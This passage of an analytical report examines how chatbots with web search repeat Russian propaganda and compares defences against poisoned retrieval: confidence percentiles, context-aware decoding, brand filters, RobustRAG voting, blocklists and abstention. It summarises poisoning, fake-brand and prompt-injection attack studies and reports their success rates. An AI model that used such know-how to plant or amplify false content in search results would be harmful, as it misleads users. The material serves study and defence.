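Finally, it multiplied the result by 18%, the share of answers in the ISD audit that cited Russian state-attributed sources. This is the weakest step for judging harm, because an answer can cite a source without repeating a false claim, and two-thirds of ISD's questions were leading or malicious. If users ask mostly neutral questions, the 11% rate is more suitable, and the total drops to about 308,000. But ISD gave equal weight to four chatbots. ChatGPT cited the most Russian sources and has far more users than the others, so weighting the results by use would raise the estimate.

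Some of the project's assumptions push its figure up and others push it down, so the figure isn't a lower limit, although the project calls it a conservative baseline. If everyone in the first step visited four times a month, the total would be about two million. The calculation supports the modest conclusion that many Europeans see answers that cite Russian state-attributed sources. It provides no estimate of how many people receive a false claim or how many believe one.

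### A test that could separate training from search

None of these audits can separate trained knowledge from search. A chatbot may reject a false claim because it learned the truth in training, recognised a propaganda outlet or found a fact-check online. It may repeat one because it learned the claim in training, read it on a page or agreed with the question. Alyukov and colleagues let the chatbots decide whether to search. The blog post about the Demos report also points out that the test can't distinguish retrieved falsehoods from remembered ones. The Odessa Journal reports that when ISD published its audit, OpenAI said part of the problem came from search results and not from manipulation of the model. ISD's design could not test this explanation, though it may be true.

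A model with a cutoff before July 2026 can't have learned the Volnoye claim in training, but that doesn't show whether training helped Claude to be cautious about it.

A benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language tests trained knowledge alone, without web search or other tools, according to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the benchmark tested 60 models in three languages with 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda narratives. Claude models took the top places, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. GDI found the same order between the two companies with search on, as expected if trained knowledge still helps when a model reads web pages. However, two companies are far too few to establish this, and the Estonian benchmark used a Claude model as its judge, which may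 have favoured other Claude models.

A better test would run the same model on the same questions under several conditions, using saved copies of the search results so that nothing else changes.

| Condition | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Search off | Trained knowledge, along with any tendency to agree with the question |
| Search on, all pages | The whole system |
| Search on, pages with the false claim removed | How much those pages change the answer |
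| Search on, false pages credited to another outlet | Knowledge of sources |

The questions should include claims from before and after the training cutoff, on both well-covered subjects and data voids. They should also include invented claims that nobody has published. If a model with search off confirms 5% of the invented claims, it is guessing or agreeing with the question, so only a rate above 5% for real propaganda claims would suggest that it learned some of them in training. The researchers would need a record of every page the model read, since citations are incomplete, and would have to repeat each question many times, because a model's answers can vary as much as Mistral Large's did.

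To detect grooming through training, researchers could compare two models with search off, one with a training cutoff before a campaign and one with a cutoff after it. Suppose the older model confirms 10% of the campaign's claims and the newer one confirms 18%. The newer model may agree with questions more readily, so the researchers should subtract any rise in the confirmation rate for the invented claims. If that rate rose from 5% to 6%, the remaining increase is (18 − 10) − (6 − 5) = 7 percentage points. This would be much better evidence of grooming than a link to a Pravda site, although the newer model might have learned the claims from ordinary news reports about them.

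The changed-outlet condition could help explain Claude's answer about Volnoye. If the warning disappeared when the same reports carried the name of an unfamiliar local newspaper, Claude had been relying on its knowledge of TASS and Sputnik. If the warning remained, Claude was probably responding to the lack of independent confirmation.

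## Ways to check search results against trained knowledge, and their costs

Developers can make a system rely more on its trained knowledge when search results may be polluted, but the system will then also reject more true corrections. To make fewer mistakes overall, it needs some sign of whether the trained knowledge or the search results are right in a particular case, such as the model's confidence, agreement among pages or the publisher's identity.

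### Comparing confidence with and without the document

Wu and colleagues tried using the model's confidence on ClashEval, their set of questions with true and falsified documents. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question without the document, and the system records the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer.
2. The model answers again with the document, and the system records the same figure.
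3. The system converts each figure to a percentile, ranking the first among the model's other answers without documents and the second among its other answers with documents.
4. The system keeps the answer with the higher percentile.

The third step matters because models are nearly always confident after reading a document, while their confidence without one is spread almost evenly from low to high. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the document's answer 95%. Comparing these probabilities directly would select the document's answer. But if 80% is higher than the model's probability for most answers it gives without documents, and 95% is only average for answers it gives with them, comparing percentiles would select the model's own answer.

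| Model | Method | Accuracy | Context bias | Prior bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No correction | 61.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | Direct comparison | 69.3% | 19.4% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | Percentiles | 75.4% | 10.7% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | No correction | 53.9% | 31.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Percentiles | 70.1% | 11.0% | 14.7% |
| Llama-3 | No correction | 50.0% | 26.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3 | Percentiles | 64.9% | 11.1% | 18.8% |

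Confidence evidently gives some indication of which answer is right. When Wu and colleagues instead replaced randomly chosen GPT-4o answers with the model's prior answers until prior bias reached the same 8.5%, accuracy was only 57.5%.

The bias figures in this table appear to be half the rates that matter to a user because of ClashEval's denominators, as explained earlier. Doubling them implies that GPT-4o followed a false document in about 21% of the cases where its own answer was right, down from 61%, and kept its own wrong answer in about 17% of the cases where the document was right, up from 4%.

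At those rates, the correction helps GPT-4o only if the model is right in more than about a quarter of its disagreements with documents. ClashEval sets that share at about half, which makes the method look better than it would with a lower share. For well-covered news, where the page might be right in 90% of disagreements, the correction would lower GPT-4o's accuracy in those disagreements from 85% to about 77%.

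The downside was larger for the weaker models, presumably because they were often confident and wrong. Percentiles also depend on the questions used for the ranking. A system that handled only breaking news would be ranking guesses against other guesses, so half of them would still land in the top half. The method also needs two answers to every question and access to word probabilities, which only three of the six models in the study provided.

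### Changing the balance word by word

A system can also mix the two sources at each word instead of choosing between finished answers. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced a method called context-aware decoding, which gives each possible next token *y* the score

(1 + α) · logit(*y* | question, document) − α · logit(*y* | question)

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores to probabilities. The first term comes from running the model with the document, and the second from running it without. When α is zero, the second term disappears and the model generates text as usual. A positive α amplifies whatever the document changed, which pushes the answer further from trained knowledge. A negative α moves the answer back towards trained knowledge, and at −1 the document has no influence.

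Suppose a model is choosing between only Paris and Lyon as the capital of France. Without a document, it gives Paris a 90% chance and Lyon 10%. After reading a false page, it gives Paris 20% and Lyon 80%. The formula then produces the following results.

| α | Probability of Paris | Probability of Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| −0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| −1 | 90% | 10% |

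Paris becomes the likelier answer once α falls below about −0.39.

Shi and colleagues tested only positive values of α, because they wanted to stop models from ignoring good documents. In their example, LLaMA reads that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answers that it has won twice. They also used documents that gave a random name in place of the right one. With α set to 1, LLaMA-30B gave the replacement name 37.7% of the time, up from 9.6%. This is an improvement on their test, but it would also help anyone trying to poison the system.

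The same formula can also reduce a document's influence. *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts* (2024) starts from the model's scores without the document and adds a weighted share of the change that the document causes. A weight below 1 is equivalent to a negative α.

But no fixed value of α works well for both true and false documents. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, checked which facts each of several small open models knew, then gave it true and false documents about those facts. When α was −1, Llama3-8B kept 92% of its right answers when given false documents but accepted only 2% of true corrections. When α was −0.25, it accepted 71% of true corrections but kept only 18% of its right answers.

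Jiang and colleagues therefore let α change at every token. Their method compares the model's highest token probability with and without the document. α is positive if the model is more confident with the document, and zero or negative otherwise. Its size grows with the difference between the two sets of probabilities, up to a limit of 1.

| Model | Right answers kept, normal | Right answers kept, varying α | Corrections accepted, normal | Corrections accepted, varying α |
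|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 4.5% | 33.3% | 59.5% | 75.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3% | 22.5% | 91.3% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0% | 15.8% | 89.5% | 85.8% |
| Llama2-13B | 1.8% | 17.0% | 86.5% | 84.3% |

The paper claims that this gain comes without sacrificing corrections, but that is slightly overstated, since three of the four models accepted 2 to 4 percentage points fewer corrections. Qwen2.5-7B's score also fell from 60.4% to 48.4% on Natural Questions, where the documents were true. And the false document still overrode the right answer in at least two-thirds of cases. All four models are small, and with normal decoding they all answered "Lyon" after reading a page that named it as the capital of France, so larger models might resist false pages better even without the change in decoding.

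Large positive values of α can also damage the writing. In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland", and Mistral-7B sometimes produced rows of underscores. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes that the method also doubles the computation, because the model has to run twice for each sample. Developers who use GPT-4 or Claude through an interface that returns only text can't apply the method themselves, so the companies that make these models would have to build it in.

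### Four defences against invented products

Luo and Chen tested four defences on FORGE, in which an invented brand replaces a real one in the top three of ten web pages. They ran the first and last defences in the table on six open models and the other two on all twelve.

| Defence | Effect on invented brands | Real recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only brands the model named without search | Removed in 95% of cases | 62–79% |
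| Keep only brands found in at least four of the ten pages | Removed in 90% of cases | 52–73% |
| Tell the model to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands | Mean fooled rate rose by 10.5 points | Not reported |
| Put pages from edited publications first and user-written pages last | Fooled rate fell from 50.4% to 42.1% | None removed |

The first defence allows the system to recommend only products the model could have named without search. It removed 68% of real recommendations on average, so a list of five would typically shrink to one or two. It also makes search almost pointless, because the system can never recommend a phone that launched after the training cutoff.

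The filter rejects real brands partly because Luo and Chen asked each model for only five brands per product and excluded everything else. A list of fifty would let through many more real brands at little extra risk, since the models almost never produced the invented names unaided. A longer list would probably help less with restaurants in Shenzhen, where a model may not know fifty real names.

The agreement filter doesn't use trained knowledge. It worked because Luo and Chen set the threshold at four pages and the invented brand appeared in three. With a threshold of three, it caught only 2% of the fakes and still removed 49% of real recommendations. An attacker would need only one more page to meet the four-page threshold, while a small honest company can't easily get more independent reviewers to write about it.

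The sceptical prompt raised the rate from 40% to 84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 48% to 80% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 21% to 51% for GPT-5.4, but lowered it from 46% to 38% for Qwen3.5-9B. Luo and Chen suggest that the instruction makes a model examine a strange name that it would otherwise have passed over in favour of familiar brands.

Another possible explanation is the wording of the prompt. It instructed models to distrust unfamiliar brands that lacked support from several independent sources, and three pages supported the invented brand. A model that followed the instruction carefully could conclude that the brand had enough support.

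The scoring may also have exaggerated the increase. A model counts as fooled if the invented name appears anywhere in its answer, even in a warning such as "I left out the Lange phone because I couldn't verify it". Luo and Chen found hardly any warnings among the 1,154 fooled answers in their main experiment, but those models had not received the sceptical prompt. Its instruction to exclude doubtful brands would make warnings much more likely.

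Of the four defences, only re-ranking reduced the problem without removing real recommendations. It changes only the order of the pages, using knowledge of publishers from a hand-made list of 63 websites. It stopped the model from recommending the fake in 219 cases, but caused it to recommend the fake in 106 others.

Those 106 cases probably make re-ranking look weaker than it would be against a real GEO firm. FORGE altered the top three pages regardless of publisher, and about 22% of pages at those ranks came from edited publications. When re-ranking moved one of these altered pages to the top, it also promoted the invented brand. A GEO firm can easily post on a forum but would find it much harder to rewrite a newspaper's phone review.

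### Letting the pages vote

Agreement among pages is more useful if one page can't influence how the model reads the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system built on this idea. It divides the retrieved passages into small groups, gets a separate answer from each group and combines the answers.

One version of RobustRAG counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword and discards the rare keywords. The model then writes a final answer from the common ones without seeing the passages again. The other version combines the groups' predictions for each next token. Since no probability can exceed 1, a single false passage has limited influence, however it is worded.

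This limit lets Xiang and colleagues prove that certain answers are safe. For a given question, they can calculate whether any planted passage, whatever its text or rank, could make the answer wrong. They focused on the case of one planted passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when nobody attacked it, and they could guarantee a correct answer for 38%. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly and had no guarantees. In tests with attacks, RobustRAG cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%. The attacks included prompt injection, which RobustRAG limits because an instruction hidden in one passage can't reach the model when it reads the other groups.

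The guarantee requires more useful passages than malicious ones. Irrelevant passages don't help, so if eight of ten don't address the question and one of the other two is false, at most one true passage remains to offset it. Xiang and colleagues argue that even a person couldn't answer reliably from the passages alone if most of them were malicious.

Data voids break this assumption, and voting can then make matters worse. Suppose three pages address a question, each has an independent probability *p* of being false, and all the false pages make the same claim. The probability that most of them are false is

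3p²(1 − p) + p³

If each page has a 20% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three independent pages is wrong about 10% of the time, but at 80% the vote is wrong about 90% of the time. Pages that copy one another are not independent, so a campaign can win the vote with copies even on a subject where most original sources are accurate.

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) extends this approach to web search by giving more weight to more reliable pages. It can use the search engine's ranking as the measure of reliability. For small sets of documents, the method looks for the largest group that don't contradict one another. In mathematics, this is the largest independent set in a graph where each point is a document and each link is a contradiction. For larger sets, the method repeatedly draws samples that favour reliable documents and combines the results.

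Weighting pages by rank helps only if rank is a good guide to reliability. Xiang and colleagues decided against using rank because attackers can manipulate it. In the searches that Luo and Chen saved, user-written pages were most common in first place, so giving the top result extra weight would often favour the page that is easiest to pollute. In a data void, the largest group of pages that agree may all be copies of the false claim.

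RobustRAG also leaves trained knowledge out of the vote. Xiang and colleagues assume that the model has no reliable prior answer, because otherwise it would not need to search. That assumption doesn't fit current assistants well, since some search for most questions, including ones they could answer unaided.

*Astute RAG* (2024) uses the model's trained knowledge alongside search results. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), the model first writes passages about the question from memory, deciding how many to write. The system then labels each passage as remembered or retrieved, and the model groups the passages that agree, identifies conflicts and discards what seems unreliable. Finally, the model writes one answer for each group and picks the best, considering where the information came from, how many sources confirm it and how confident the model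 is.

Astute RAG's remembered passages should help most when the model knows the subject and search returns mainly bad pages, which is where RobustRAG fails. A remembered passage giving Paris as the answer could outweigh several pages giving Lyon. For an event after the training cutoff, though, the model can only write nothing or invent something. If it learned a false claim in training, its passage will support polluted pages that repeat the claim and may look like independent confirmation. Astute RAG also lacks a guarantee comparable to RobustRAG's, because the model judges the evidence itself and a persuasive page can sway it.

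Other defences have done poorly against planted texts. Zhang and colleagues tested seven in their benchmark of 13 poisoning attacks. Those that tried to detect and remove planted texts made almost no difference to most attacks. Combining detection with changes to the prompt or the system worked best, but gave only partial protection.

### Blocking known propaganda sites

A blocklist doesn't require the model to judge pages. GDI compiled a list of 191 sites that it says are tied to hostile states and tested Claude's answers with and without the list. Sites on the list appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the blocklist and for one answer with it.

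Yet GDI detected no change in how often Claude agreed with the false or contested claims. Ten of the 34 answers agreed in one condition and 13 in the other. With so few answers, chance could easily produce a difference of 20 percentage points, so the test can't show that the list was useless. It does suggest that removing the sites isn't enough to remove their claims.

One likely reason is that other sites carry the same material, as with the Pravda network's claims. Blocking also doesn't fill a data void. If a search returns only false pages and the system removes them all, the model has to decline, guess or accept the question's premise.

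Blocklists also have practical limits. OpenAI's search tool accepts at most 100 blocked domains, so a developer couldn't enter GDI's whole list. A new site gets through until someone adds it. Blocking a state news agency also prevents the model from accurately reporting what that government said, which users sometimes want to know.

### Training a model to judge which side is right

Training could in principle do better than a fixed rule, because a model can learn to consider several signs at once. But if true and false documents look the same in the training examples, the model can learn only how much to trust documents in general, not when to trust them. This may have happened when Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, which became better at keeping right answers but less willing to accept true corrections.

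Jiang and colleagues compared several signals for deciding whether to favour the document, which provides some evidence about which ones are worth learning. Checking only whether the document changed the model's top choice was barely better than chance, since a change doesn't show which choice is wrong. Comparing the model's confidence with and without the document worked clearly better.

A model's confidence is a limited sign of whether a claim is true, because a fluent false page can make the model very confident. Better training examples would also include the publisher, the date and whether the sources are independent. For instance, one example could show a claim in a news agency's report and another could show the same claim in three copied blog posts, and the correct response would depend on the source. Developers would have to keep updating these examples, or attackers would learn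 to imitate the signs of a good source.

### Declining to answer or naming the source

All methods that choose between the model's answer and the document's can fail when both are wrong. Jiang and colleagues left such cases out of their tests because combining two wrong answers could not be expected to produce the right one. These cases are probably common in data voids, where the model has little knowledge of the topic and the pages it retrieves are mostly false.

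The system can then decline to answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points and declining scores zero. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is greater than

c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer when its answer is more than 50% likely to be right. For a drug dose, where a wrong answer might do nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold should be 90%. When trained knowledge and a page disagree and neither is clearly more reliable, the system should therefore decline to give the dose but might reasonably still recommend a restaurant.

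Models don't estimate these chances well. In the *FutureBench* tests, for example, GPT-5.1 declined to answer some questions even when the passage was true.

A system that declines to answer too easily also lets attackers suppress a true answer without getting the system to state a false one. Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks that plant texts to make a system reply "I don't know". The attacks succeeded on 59% to 87% of questions from Natural Questions, but on only 1% to 4% after the researchers added many correct texts to the collection. This kind of attack could therefore hide an obscure scandal but fail to hide a famous one that many pages report accurately.

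A system can report the claim and say who made it instead of declining to answer. This gives the user more information than a refusal and doesn't require the system to decide who is right. GDI accepts answers that use state-aligned sources, as long as they name the source and say whether anyone else has confirmed the claim. One of Mistral Large's eight answers about Volnoye did this well. It attributed the claim to the Russian Ministry of Defence, said that Russia sometimes exaggerates its territorial gains, and recommended independent groups that map the fighting.

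Another of the eight answers correctly attributed the claim to the ministry but gave no warning. The claim still reached the user, and only readers who already know how reliable the ministry's reports are would take its name as a warning.
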